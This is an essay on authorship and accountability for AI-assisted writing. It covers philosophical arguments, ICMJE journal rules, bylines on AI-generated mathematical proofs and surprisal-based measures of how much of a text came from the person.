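Better models can't refute the premise about authorship, because it is a claim about a concept. But the premise about ChatGPT is partly a claim about a machine, and some of the support for it is out of date. Many current models take in images and sound, and can look things up. The paper also denied that ChatGPT knows anything because it is right merely by luck, but that isn't true of a model that reads the council's budget paper before citing a visitor number.

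The argument from simplicity is weak. A neuroscientist might one day explain every movement of the nurse's fingers without mentioning her intentions, and nobody would conclude that she had none. A lack of knowledge isn't enough to show that a model asserts nothing, either. Some philosophers hold that people must know what they assert, but liars make assertions without knowing them to be true.

The argument about responsibility is the most durable. Van Woudenberg and colleagues say that ChatGPT could not assert anything even if its designers had made truth the aim, because it can't take responsibility for its output. It can print "I'm sorry", but it can't pay damages, and there is little reason to think it feels remorse. They accept that a future AI might be an author, but think it would have to be able to owe people something, and that greater accuracy would not be enough for that.

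### Artifacts without authors

If the model isn't the author of its output, perhaps no one is. Philosophers often describe artifacts as intentional products of human activity, which suggests that every artifact has an author. In *Artifacts Without Authors* (2024), Irmak argues that generative AI has produced the first exceptions. Klenk counts both Irmak and Tamer Nawar, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Authorship Gaps* (2024), among those who regard AI outputs as authorless works.

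The company that built the model had no particular essay in mind, which counts against treating it as the missing author, though it is the obvious candidate. Van Woudenberg and colleagues distinguish a developer's responsibility for making a text possible from responsibility for what the text says.

The usual examples are whole texts, such as a student paper that came entirely from ChatGPT. But the argument doesn't depend on length, so a paragraph or an even shorter passage could also lack an author. Suppose the librarian's notes listed the visitor numbers and, separately, a cut in opening hours, and the model wrote that visits had held steady "despite" the cut. Both facts came from the librarian, but the model added the suggestion that the cut should have driven people away. He checked the figures and may never have noticed the addition.

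In the *alternating draft*, it would be hard to tell where a part with no author began and ended, because a single sentence could contain the teacher's claim, the model's qualification of it and a verb she had restored. The draft might still contain ideas she never thought of.

A reader can't see any of this, and will normally assume that the person in the byline is asserting every sentence. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues against the reply that this doesn't matter. According to that reply, even if a model only makes "quasi-assertions", its sentences could pass on information as well as a person's, and passengers learn as much from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it.

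The airport comparison is misleading because an airport vouches for its announcements, whether a person or a machine reads them out. When the model produced the shopkeeper's *picked output*, nobody vouched for its figure for how many children use the library. A reader who asks who asserts that figure wants to know whether anyone vouches for it.

### Becoming an author by adoption

The most direct answer is that the shopkeeper vouched for the figure when he submitted the essay under his name. Van Woudenberg and colleagues accept this kind of answer. Following the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, they hold that people can become authors by appropriating a text and using it to say something of their own. If a snail's trail on a beach happens to read "I love you", your partner can make it a declaration of love by writing "Really! —Elizabeth" underneath. Likewise, a printed card that says "You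 can do it!" becomes encouragement when a friend signs it.

Other writers make similar allowances. According to *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fisher holds that a model determines too many details of its output for prompting to make that output the user's speech, but he would attribute the output to a user who endorses it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) reports that Ruyant treats chatbot outputs as props in a game of make-believe, but grants that they become real emails or news when people adopt them as their own.

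Elizabeth adopted three words that she could see at a glance. It is less clear that someone can adopt 1,000 words that way. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a much more thorough process in its AI statement. The scholar who wrote it used models for editing and for finding counterarguments, but evaluated every claim and formulation they supplied, verified the facts and citations, and reviewed and revised all the final wording. The librarian, who checked only the figures, probably committed himself to the word "despite" as well, just as people can be bound by contracts they have only skimmed. But it would be a stretch to say that he believed what the word implied.

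Adoption also creates a difficulty for the conservative view. Van Woudenberg and colleagues begin with the example of Alice, a student who hands in a paper that ChatGPT wrote. They say her teacher is right to be annoyed because the paper doesn't reflect Alice's authorship. But Alice put her name on it, and if a signature is enough for adoption, she is its author. The best solution is that adoption gives a person an author's responsibilities but not the credit for composing the text, so Alice must answer for every mistake in the paper but doesn't deserve an A+ for it.

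Power, in a doctoral thesis on AI-generated poems, sets a stricter condition. A poet can reclaim an authorless text only by transforming it according to her own intentions, treating the model as a muse that gets the poem started. This would make the teacher an author and exclude the shopkeeper. The condition suits poetry better than a letter to the council, because readers of poetry care a great deal about who came up with the words.

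Anyone who argues that the shopkeeper became the essay's author by adopting it concedes that the essay had no author while the shopkeeper was still reading it, and that signing it did not change where its words came from.

### Less credit, the same blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using a model makes credit harder to earn but doesn't reduce the blame for harm, because carelessness is enough for blame while credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. They expect that as models do more of the work, there will be "achievement gaps", where nobody can claim a useful text as an achievement.

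The *picked output* fits this well. Suppose the essay persuades two councillors to vote against the closure. The shopkeeper deserves thanks for sending it in, and perhaps for noticing which of the ten openings was the most moving, but it would be odd to praise his prose. Now suppose the figure for the children is twice the real one, and a councillor uses the mistake to discredit the campaign. The shopkeeper can't excuse himself by saying he spent only twenty minutes on the essay, because he could have phoned the library to check the figure.

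Still, the shopkeeper is fully to blame only for publishing a number he hadn't checked, not for inventing it. He was careless, whereas a resident who made up the figure himself would have been lying. If the model has no intentions, nobody is to blame for the invention in the way a liar would be. So the gap affects blame as well as credit. The shopkeeper would be in much the same position if he had copied the number from an anonymous leaflet, which suggests that the asymmetry has more to do with how little it takes to be blameworthy than with AI.

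Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested how the public judges a similar case in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*. Their 1,802 participants, in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore, read about a person called Robin who either writes a blog post by hand or has a model write one, which Robin skims and publishes. The post is full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

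When Robin used a standard model instead of writing by hand, Robin received about 25 points less credit in the United States, 19 in Britain and 12 in China. Blame did not change significantly in the United States or China, and it rose by 11 points in Britain. A programming error spoiled this comparison in Singapore. Earp and colleagues caution against comparing credit directly with blame, because they measured the two on different scales. But credit fell and blame did not, as the theory predicts.

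Another result is harder to explain by effort. When Robin used a model fine-tuned on Robin's own earlier writing, the credit Robin received was statistically indistinguishable from the credit for writing by hand, although Robin did no more work on this post. Some participants explained that the output still drew on Robin's ideas. They apparently counted work done years before, which would help a columnist with a large archive more than a shopkeeper writing to the paper for the first time.

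### Was there ever a single author?

Another reply is that the gap is not new, because no text ever came from one person alone. In "The Death of the Author" (1968), the critic Roland Barthes wrote that it is "language which speaks, not the author", and described texts as tissues of quotation. A year earlier, according to *The question of AI authorship*, the novelist Italo Calvino said in a lecture that writers were already writing machines and that a mechanical device could take his place.

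If everyone assembles sentences from what others have written, the nurse's words aren't entirely her own either. Van Woudenberg and colleagues answer that Barthes was attacking the Romantic idea of the author as a uniquely original genius, not claiming that we can do without authors. That seems a fair reading, but it makes their own condition that an author writes "his own words" harder to defend.

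In his 1969 lecture "What Is an Author?", Michel Foucault argued that an author's name groups texts together and affects how people receive them, and that only some texts have an author in this sense. He said that a private letter has a signer and a contract has a guarantor, but neither has an author. The shopkeeper could be called the guarantor of his essay if he is willing to correct it.

Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, draw on both thinkers. They argue that creative work has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, and that the idea of the solitary author conceals this dependence. But they call "AI authorship" a category mistake, because a statistical system can't be accountable or justify itself in a dialogue, and they insist that identifiable people must remain answerable for what it produces. Gunkel (2025), in *Prompted by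 me. Generated by ChatGPT*, goes further and treats the algorithm as an active participant in generating meaning.

Even if Gunkel is right, the reader still has nobody to ask about the children. People who say authorship was always distributed are describing where texts come from, and most of them, including Uebel and Hamamra, concede that responsibility can't be distributed in the same way. Barthes quoted and recombined like everyone else, but a reader who objected could write to him.

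### Authorship as a position someone takes up

If nobody is the sole origin of a text, its author might instead be whoever answers for it. *What Makes Creation Human?* describes this as a position of "giving and asking for reasons", whose holder can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. Moruzzi, in *Big Tech is wrong*, likewise bases authorship on agency, responsibility and expression rather than on output alone. Levy, as mentioned earlier, disagrees about responsibility in the case of academic papers.

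The shopkeeper can do part of what this position involves. He can look up the figure if a reader asks about it, print a correction and apologise. But he didn't put the figure in, so any reason he gives for it will be one he found afterwards.

*What Makes Creation Human?* therefore requires more than a willingness to answer for the text. The person's reasons must shape the work as it develops, and she must be able to reject the system's direction and set a new one. Making the final selection isn't enough. The teacher meets this condition in how she developed the central argument. The librarian meets it for the claims but hardly for the order or the tone.

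Anyone who defines authorship by accountability accepts that readers may no longer be able to tell from an author's name who came up with the words or arguments. Under this definition, a text can also have no author, as happened when the newspaper *Argonaut* printed AI-generated articles under invented names. Its publisher may well be liable for those articles, but publishers are often liable for what real reporters write too, without being the authors.

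A person can also hold the position without feeling that they do. *Owning what one did not make* proposes that people who had little influence over a text may see the system as its source and feel less obliged to explain it. This hypothesis is about people's feelings and doesn't change their duties. The shopkeeper might sincerely regard a wrong figure as the model's mistake, but he would still have to correct it.

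## Who may sign a scientific paper

Scientific journals require authors to accept accountability for a paper before it is published, whereas the shopkeeper can publish his essay first and decide later how far he will answer for it. Journals usually also require authors to have done a certain share of the work. The best-known rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations have influenced journals well beyond medicine.

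### The four criteria

Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafted the work, or reviewed it critically "for important intellectual content";
3. gave final approval to the published version;
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which means ensuring that any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part gets a proper investigation and an answer.

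The byline must list everyone who meets all four criteria and no one else. Other contributors go in the acknowledgments, including people who only raised money, provided general supervision of the research group or helped with the writing. Colleagues may not exclude someone by denying them the chance to meet the second or third criterion. If a student designed the experiment, for example, the head of the laboratory has to let her review the draft and approve the final version.

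The rules allow authors to divide the work, but each author should know which co-authors are responsible for which parts and have confidence in their integrity. The authors decide among themselves who qualifies, and the journal's editor doesn't arbitrate.

### Where a model passes and where it fails

A model can do the kinds of work that the first two criteria describe. Drafting comes most easily to language models, but they can also contribute to a paper's conception. Levy points out that researchers already ask models for objections to their arguments and for rebuttals to those objections. A person who supplied good objections and rebuttals could become a co-author at many reputable journals.

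Whether a model can give final approval is harder to judge. A research group could have a model read the last version and block the submission if it finds an error, which is roughly what a careful co-author does. But a co-author who refuses her approval can take her name off the paper and the others can't stop her, whereas the group can switch off the model's veto at any time.

The model fails the fourth criterion because it can't agree to be accountable. Nothing happens to it if an investigation into the paper goes badly. A university can discipline a researcher who invented data, and other scientists can stop trusting her. The ICMJE excludes chatbots for this reason, saying they can't be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. The model could still do much of the investigating, such as rerunning an analysis when a reader queries a table, and it might do this faster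 than the authors would.

The exclusion therefore has little to do with how much the model contributed. A postdoctoral researcher who had done as much of the design and drafting would have a right to see the final version and a strong claim to authorship.

### The rules of January 2026

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. According to ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, authors should not list an AI system as an author or cite it as one, and they should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

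ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* asks for this disclosure in both the cover letter and the paper. AI help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, and AI help with data collection, analysis or figures goes in the methods section. Failing to disclose may call for a correction, and editors may treat it as misconduct "in some circumstances". The statement can be short. Hurshman and colleagues, who defend authorship without writing, report that they used GPT-5 to help format one box and used no AI for anything else.

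The acknowledgments are a slightly odd place for a model. Readers may assume that the people thanked there endorse the paper, so the ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from those people. A model cannot endorse a paper or give permission, so thanking it only records the use of a tool.

These rules don't limit how much of a paper a model may write, but they tell authors to "carefully review and edit" its output. The ICMJE's stated concern is that the output may be incorrect, incomplete or biased. An author who reads a draft closely and finds nothing to correct has therefore probably done what the committee wants, even though "edit", taken literally, would require a change.

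### Which of the four residents could sign

Suppose the four residents had each submitted a paper to a medical journal on whether library closures make older people lonelier, and had made it the way they made their essays.

| Criterion | Nurse (corrected draft) | Librarian (supplied points) | Shopkeeper (picked output) | Teacher (alternating draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conception, design or data | yes | yes | hardly | yes |
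| Drafting or critical review | yes | only if he reviews more than the figures | no | yes |
| Final approval | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Accountability | yes | yes | yes, if he agrees to it | yes |

The librarian can sign the paper without having written a sentence of it if he reviews the draft critically, because the second criterion requires either drafting or critical review. Checking only the figures, as he did with the essay, would not be enough. In a medical paper, a "despite" like the one the model added to his essay could suggest an effect that nobody had tested, and a critical reviewer ought to notice that.

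Medical journals already accept papers in which someone not listed as an author wrote most of the sentences. A professional medical writer may turn a team's results into a manuscript, and under the ICMJE's rules, writing assistance alone doesn't make that writer an author. The main difference with the librarian's paper would be that nobody could ask its writer what a sentence meant.

The shopkeeper fails the first two criteria, and his willingness to answer for the paper doesn't make up for that. The model fails the fourth. Since neither meets all four, no one can be named as the paper's author, and a journal that follows the ICMJE should reject it.

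The teacher qualifies even though the central argument began with the model. The first criterion requires a substantial contribution to the conception of the work, and she made one when she developed the argument. She can't say which sentences are hers, but this matters less here than in copyright law. She has no co-author who could be responsible for the others, so she has to answer for all of them.

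### Listing contributions by role

A byline doesn't show what each author did, so many journals also print a statement of contributions. These statements usually use CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which lists fourteen roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it. One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. Some journals also let authors mark each contribution as lead, equal or supporting.

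Most of these terms would describe a model's work well enough, since a model can write software, analyse data, draw figures and produce the original draft. But each role needs a contributor's name beside it, and journals expect the name of a person. For the librarian's paper, the accurate entry under "original draft" would be the model. If the journal accepts only people, he has to claim a role he didn't perform or leave it empty.

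Journals could solve this by letting authors enter a tool and its version beside a role. That wouldn't make the model an author, because CRediT describes contributions and doesn't set a threshold for authorship. The ICMJE likewise says that contribution statements remove much of the ambiguity about who did what but don't settle how much someone must contribute to qualify as an author.

Even with such an entry, the list would be too coarse for some purposes. "Reviewing and editing" covers both the 62 small corrections to the nurse's draft and the thirty turns in which the teacher and the model rewrote each other's text. None of the fourteen roles includes responsibility for the result, so a reader could see every role correctly assigned in a statement and still not know whom to ask about a mistake.

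### The senior author who writes nothing

Hurshman and colleagues point out that in many fields, large teams produce the papers, and scientists already accept that a senior author may guide the project, determine its scope and vouch for its integrity without writing a word. They argue that someone who directs a language model can do the same things, even if the model generates the complete draft. They conclude that journals should either recognise this as legitimate authorship or fundamentally revise their criteria.

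They limit the claim to LLM use under specific conditions. For the analogy to work, the person must at least guide the project, set its scope and be able to vouch for the result, since that is what makes the senior author an author. The librarian guided his paper through his notes, but whether he can vouch for it depends on how well he reads the draft. The shopkeeper set only the topic and the position, so the comparison doesn't support calling him an author.

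One could escape the dilemma by denying that the silent senior author is a legitimate author. The ICMJE says that general supervision of a research group doesn't by itself qualify anyone for authorship, and some laboratory heads who sign everything their group produces are probably breaking this rule. Journals could keep the criteria and apply them more strictly to laboratory heads and prompters alike. This would exclude the senior authors with the weakest claims. But a professor who conceived the study, went through the draft line by line and accepted accountability meets all four criteria, and so does a person who did the same with a model's draft. In such cases the argument of Hurshman and colleagues succeeds under the ICMJE's existing wording.

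The analogy is weaker for vouching. A professor can vouch for an analysis she didn't run because she knows the student who ran it, and that student has a reputation to protect and usually signs the paper too. When the ICMJE asks authors to know which co-author is responsible for which part, it assumes that every part has such a person. The librarian has no such co-author for his third paragraph. He can still sign, but he needs to check the draft more thoroughly than many professors check their students' work.

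Whoever signs a paper also needs to be competent to check it. Senior scientists can recognise an implausible result because they have usually spent years doing the work they now supervise. A first-year student who guides a model through a paper on a method she has never used may be unable to tell if the model applied it wrongly. She could sincerely accept accountability for the paper, but her assurance would give readers very little reason to trust it.

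Credit is a separate problem. In many sciences the senior author's name comes last, and colleagues know what that position means. The librarian's name would stand alone, so readers would normally assume he had also done the writing. That may not matter much in a laboratory report, where the achievement is the experiment, but in philosophy or bioethics finding the exact wording is often a large part of the work. A disclosure could correct the impression if it said that the model had drafted the whole text, not merely that the author had used AI.

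Douglas Portmore, the editor of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, would go further. In initial guidelines quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, he gives his personal view that authors should put text borrowed from an AI in quotation marks, as they would with text borrowed from a person. The librarian's whole paper would then have to be in quotation marks. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in the comments that graduate students often adopt wording from their advisers without marking it. This is a good objection when an AI has reworded a sentence, but hardly when it has written a whole paper.

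### Authors who can't answer for the whole paper

Levy challenges the fourth criterion itself. He is responding to the Committee on Publication Ethics, an influential adviser to academic publishers, which excludes AI tools as authors because they can't take responsibility for the submitted work. Levy takes responsibility to mean answerability, the ability to assert a paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees that AI systems lack this ability but argues that many human authors lack it too.

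A statistician may analyse the data for a study and barely understand the hypothesis. A doctor at one site of a clinical trial may contribute something indispensable and have nothing useful to say about the rest of the project. In what Levy calls "radically collaborative" research, often nobody understands both the overall result and how each component supports it. Some sciences rely on computer models developed over so many years that no one can now answer for every choice in them. Levy also cites the philosopher Quill Kukla, who observed that ghostwriters sometimes seem no less able to take responsibility for a paper than its official authors.

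He sees three options for journals:

- They could stop requiring accountability and give authorship to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. AI systems could then be authors, and some already should be.
- They could enforce the ICMJE's criteria. This would exclude AI systems and also many people who now sign papers, who might get a lesser status that Levy calls "authorship-lite". Some important papers would have no full author.
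- They could require each author to be accountable only for their own contribution. This would keep most current human authors and still exclude AI.

Levy considers the last option the least revisionary but doesn't insist on it. He was bolder in a blog post, *AI Authorship*, where he wrote that it seems arbitrary to require responsibility of machines when science doesn't require it of people, although he thought papers should still have some human authors. A reader objected that treating a model as a co-author could make people feel less obliged to check its output.

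Local accountability works well in a team of people because their separate responsibilities can cover the whole paper. If a model did one of the parts, nobody is accountable for that part. In the *supplied points* paper, the librarian would be accountable for his fourteen points, but nobody would be accountable for the sentences. A journal that chose this option would also need a rule making a person accountable for each part a model produced. A single author would then be accountable for everything.

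The ICMJE's fourth criterion can also be read more mildly, as requiring only that authors make sure someone investigates and resolves questions about the paper. Levy rejects this reading as too undemanding, because a research coordinator who had no part in the research could do that. But the coordinator would still fail the first criterion, and an author has to meet all four, so the fourth doesn't have to pick out authors by itself. On this reading the statistician can sign honestly, because she only has to make sure that questions about the clinical data reach someone who can answer them.

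Editors have conceded part of Levy's description. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* acknowledges that the ICMJE criteria are "not always practical" and that "honorary" authors who don't meet them often appear in bylines. It prefers a recommendation by Marcia McNutt and colleagues that each author answer personally for her own contribution and ensure that questions about the other parts get resolved, even where she played no role. This comes close to Levy's third option but covers every part of the paper. McNutt and colleagues also count drafting as one of several contributions that can qualify someone, so the librarian would not need the word "or".

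Other editors and societies have kept a stricter view. Wührl and colleagues report that the Association for Computing Machinery expects all authors to take equal responsibility for a paper. Portmore wants authors to take moral and legal responsibility for the assertions, arguments and sources in a submission, not only for using the tool. He adds that an AI can't make legal declarations or sign the copyright agreement.

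Levy's own article ends with a statement that he is "solely responsible for the overall content as guarantor". Naming a guarantor is a sensible way to handle the problem he describes. A team can divide its detailed knowledge among many authors as long as one of them agrees to take responsibility for the whole paper, which a model can't do.

### Bylines on AI-generated proofs

In most papers written with a model, the person understands the argument, but this can no longer be assumed for AI-generated mathematics. *AI and Mathematical Research* (Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom, 2026) observes that with AI, people can publish correct results under their names without understanding them. It concludes that a published result is no longer enough to establish authorship.

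Mathematicians traditionally expect an author to understand the argument, to have verified it and to take full responsibility for it. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), restates this norm. AGMAI consists of nine unpaid mathematicians who came together after OpenAI approached some of them about an advisory board. They recommend that a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated result treat it like any other paper, by posting it, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it.

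For papers that nobody yet understands, the group recommends that the company that ran the model publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the cost. The company should also have a computer check the proof where possible and pay for the work of understanding it. Such a paper has a responsible institution but no author in the traditional sense.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 was largely of this kind. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results (Chen 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists the company as its author and credits the manuscripts to "an internal frontier model". It doesn't say who signs the individual manuscripts or name a mathematician who takes responsibility for any of them.

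*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 percent of the results had complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. The repairs also meet the mild reading of the fourth criterion, since somebody raised a question and somebody resolved it. A company can evidently do this for hundreds of papers at once. Supplying a person who understands each proof is much harder, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences for that purpose.

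An earlier dispute showed that accountability requires more than correctness. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model in a paper of nearly 250 pages. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, the model generated the mathematical arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. This reverses the *supplied points* case. If the people contributed only to the writing and the formal checking, they would struggle to meet the ICMJE's first criterion, and the model still fails the fourth.

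One of the results improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper of his and presented it as new. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that he accused OpenAI of misconduct. A company spokesperson replied, "We take responsibility for the correctness of these results", and promised small updates to the paper.

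Miller's complaint was about credit, and the proof could be entirely correct and still need to cite him. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last, but not where the steps came from. The ICMJE holds authors responsible for accuracy and originality, among other things, and a Lean certificate helps with the first but not the second. To check originality, the people who prepared the paper had to search the literature. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a Cambridge mathematician who criticised the publicity around the results, believed they had done their best.

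Google DeepMind's two number theory papers of 2 December 2026 came from an AI system guided by a mathematician, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*. The main paper proves one case of a 1984 conjecture about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in a number system. Radar Digital reports that Cogentic, a system of cooperating AI agents, produced the discovery and the later advances under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at DeepMind and Concordia University. It also reports DeepMind's statement that it has checked the main theorems of both papers in Lean and will publish the code soon. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) similarly reports that Cogentic generated the arguments and that DeepMind and Pagano posted the papers. Neither press account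 reproduces the papers' bylines.

A Chinese report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), summarises the main paper's section on how Pagano and Cogentic worked together. Cogentic first showed that the average in question is bounded. The researchers pushed it to find the exact value, and it completed the proof. Pagano worked out the central idea only after that, from what the agents had written. He turned it into a method for every odd prime and gave that back to Cogentic, which used it to prove the main theorem of the second paper. A second AI system, Aletheia2, helped digest Cogentic's output and polish the text.

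Pagano therefore has a stronger claim to the second paper than to the first. The second paper's theorem grew out of a method he had formulated, so he contributed to its conception. For the first, he guided a search whose result he didn't yet understand. He resembles Hurshman and colleagues' senior author, except that he understood the result only after it was proved. He did understand it before publication, when an author has to be able to vouch for the work.

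The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello et al., 2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not to automated systems. It is right about responsibility, for the same reasons that the ICMJE's rules exclude models as authors. Its claim about credit is less clearly right. Some of the credit for a model's proof belongs to the mathematicians whose ideas it combined, such as Miller. But crediting Pagano with finding the first proof would be inaccurate, and the paper itself avoids doing so.

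In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), thirty-two mathematicians who met at Harvard in October 2026 suggest a more workable division, in which large groups specify roles such as investigation, validation and writing, as laboratory scientists do. Where the roles aren't distinct, the authors should together understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, and no computer check replaces this.

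They also want departments to give less weight to being the first to prove something, especially when an AI tool can find the argument with little work, and more to making a proof intelligible. Pagano did a good deal to make the proof intelligible, but a hiring committee would have to read the section on collaboration as well as the byline to see that.

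## Measuring how much of a text came from the person

The paper on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture explains in words what Pagano did and what the AI agents did. A hiring committee with two hundred applications, or a teacher with thirty essays, might prefer a number. Several research groups now offer one, but they count different things, so the same essay can score high by one method and low by another.

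### How much of the text the prompt predicts

One prominent measure relies on surprisal, the negative logarithm (here to base 2) of the probability a model gives a text. In the toy example of the dog, the model gave "cat" a probability of 0.659, which is a surprisal of 0.6 bits, and "car" a probability of 0.099, which is 3.3 bits. Suppose the prompt had mentioned a dog that chases cars, and this raised the probability of "car" to 0.8. Its surprisal would fall to 0.3 bits, so the prompt would account for 3 of the 3.3 bits.

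Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, do this calculation for a whole text. Let *x* be what the person typed and *y* the text that came out. *I(y)* is the surprisal of the text without any prompt, added up over all its tokens, and *I(y|x)* is its surprisal given the prompt. The person's share is

$$\text{human share} = \frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}$$

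Suppose an essay of 1,300 tokens has a surprisal of 2,600 bits without the prompt and 1,950 bits with it. The prompt accounts for 650 bits, so the person's share is 650 divided by 2,600, or 0.25. If the person had typed in a complete draft and the model had only polished it, nearly every token would be easy to predict from the draft, so the share would be close to 1.

The share depends partly on factors that have little to do with the person. When Xie and colleagues asked for longer texts from the same titles, the shares fell, and they generally fell at higher sampling temperatures too. If the librarian had given the same fourteen notes but asked for 2,000 words instead of 1,000, his share would have been smaller. That makes sense as a measure of how much of the text came from him, but not as a measure of how much work he did.

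The measure also counts anything hard to predict as information, whether or not it matters. A five-digit visitor number that the model could not predict counts for up to 16.6 bits. The librarian's reply to the objection that everyone has a phone may count for very little, because a model would probably have produced it anyway. Xie and colleagues warn against equating this kind of contribution with creativity or originality.

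### Choosing one essay out of ten

The formula doesn't count the shopkeeper's choice of the seventh essay, because *x* includes only what he typed. Adding the choice to his input would hardly change the result.

Let *p* be the probability that one run of his prompt produces a particular essay. The probability that this essay appears at least once in ten runs is at most 10*p*, so choosing among the ten can make it at most ten times as likely to end up in the newspaper, even if he would always pick it. That lowers its surprisal by at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, which is roughly 0.13% of a 2,600-bit essay. By the same reasoning, Jason Allen's choice among some 2,500 Midjourney images contributed at most 11.3 bits.

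Many small choices can add up. Someone who chooses one of ten versions for each of fifty sentences contributes up to 166 bits, about 6 percent of the information in the same essay.

Copyright law may value a selection differently than a count of bits does. The U.S. Copyright Office registered Elisa Shupe's selection and arrangement of ChatGPT's sentences. If she had put 100 finished passages in order, there would have been about 2⁵²⁵ possible orders, so her arrangement would be worth at most 525 bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens at 2 bits each has 200,000 bits, so the arrangement would account for about a quarter of one percent of the book. Xie and colleagues advise caution in copyright cases because editing, selecting and compiling can be significant creative work. A bit count measures how many alternatives a person rejected, but not whether rejecting them took any taste.

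### How well the measure has done in tests

Xie and colleagues took 2,000 items from each of four domains: news articles, scientific abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. They had language models polish the original text or write a new one from a summary, the title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The scores generally decreased in that order. The method also worked when one model wrote the text and another calculated the surprisal, which is useful because companies often don't release their models' probabilities.

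Xie and colleagues also had three annotators compare 1,500 pairs of texts, each with its prompt, and say which involved the greater human contribution. The majority agreed with the formula on 95.93 percent of the pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the pairs all had scores more than 0.1 apart, which excluded the close calls, and most of the disagreements came from pairs less than 0.2 apart. The instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the person's input relative to the total information in the output, so the annotators were estimating by eye what the formula calculates. Their agreement is good evidence that the formula works as designed, but we can learn little from it about whether people would otherwise understand "contribution" this way.

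The measure also gave sensible results on real conversations. The team scored 2,000 requests for creative writing and 500 requests for editing from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and the editing requests usually scored higher. In the two examples they printed, the editing request scored 92.86 percent human and the creative writing request scored 16.14 percent.

Often nobody has the prompt, or the text went through so many rounds that it's unclear what should count as the prompt. In the teacher's *alternating draft*, for example, her input included a lot of the model's writing by the thirtieth turn. For these texts, Xie and colleagues estimate a minimum human share. They assume that, given any prompt that could plausibly have led to the text, the text's surprisal per token would not exceed a set limit, about 0.8 bits for Llama-3. On the same 1,500 pairs, this estimate agreed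 with the annotators 92.87 percent of the time.

The estimate depends only on how unusual the text is. The invented essay above averages 2 bits per token, so its minimum human share would be 1 − 0.8/2, or 0.6. That is more than twice the share of 0.25 calculated from the actual prompt. The supposed minimum is too high whenever a model's text is less predictable than assumed.

A user can also deliberately inflate the original measure. Amin, Lu and Yin (2026), in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, added a few random codes to a prompt and told the model to copy them into its article. The prompt made these otherwise unguessable codes almost certain to appear, so the measured human share rose although the person had contributed nothing of substance. The same article could look mostly human or mostly machine-made, depending on whether the evaluator's copy of the prompt included the codes. Filtering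 out codes wouldn't help much, because names, quotations and the librarian's genuine visitor numbers raise the score in the same way.

### What a person adds to what a model would write anyway

*Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) raises other objections to the first measure. That measure compares the prompt with no prompt at all, but even a minimal request names a task. The shopkeeper's one line makes words like "library" and "council" much more predictable, and he gets credit for all of them. The measure also requires the prompt, which a reader of the finished text doesn't have. The version without the prompt doesn't distinguish unusual content from unusual style.

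Their own method takes its name from a baseball statistic that compares a player with the replacement a team could easily hire. The replacement here is whatever a model writes from the task description alone. For news articles, where the task description is the headline, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Have the model write an article from the headline. This is the reference.
2. Extract a list of facts from the reference, and aim for the same number of facts from the article under examination. Each fact goes into a fixed form with a subject, an action, an object and any quantity, date or quotation, so that little of the original wording survives.
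3. Have the model rebuild both articles from their facts at about the original length. Measure how surprising each rebuilt article is, per token, to a model that has only the headline.
4. If the rebuilt versions of the examined article are more surprising than those of the reference, by a statistical test, remove some facts from both lists and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when the test no longer finds a difference. The score is the fraction of the facts removed by then.

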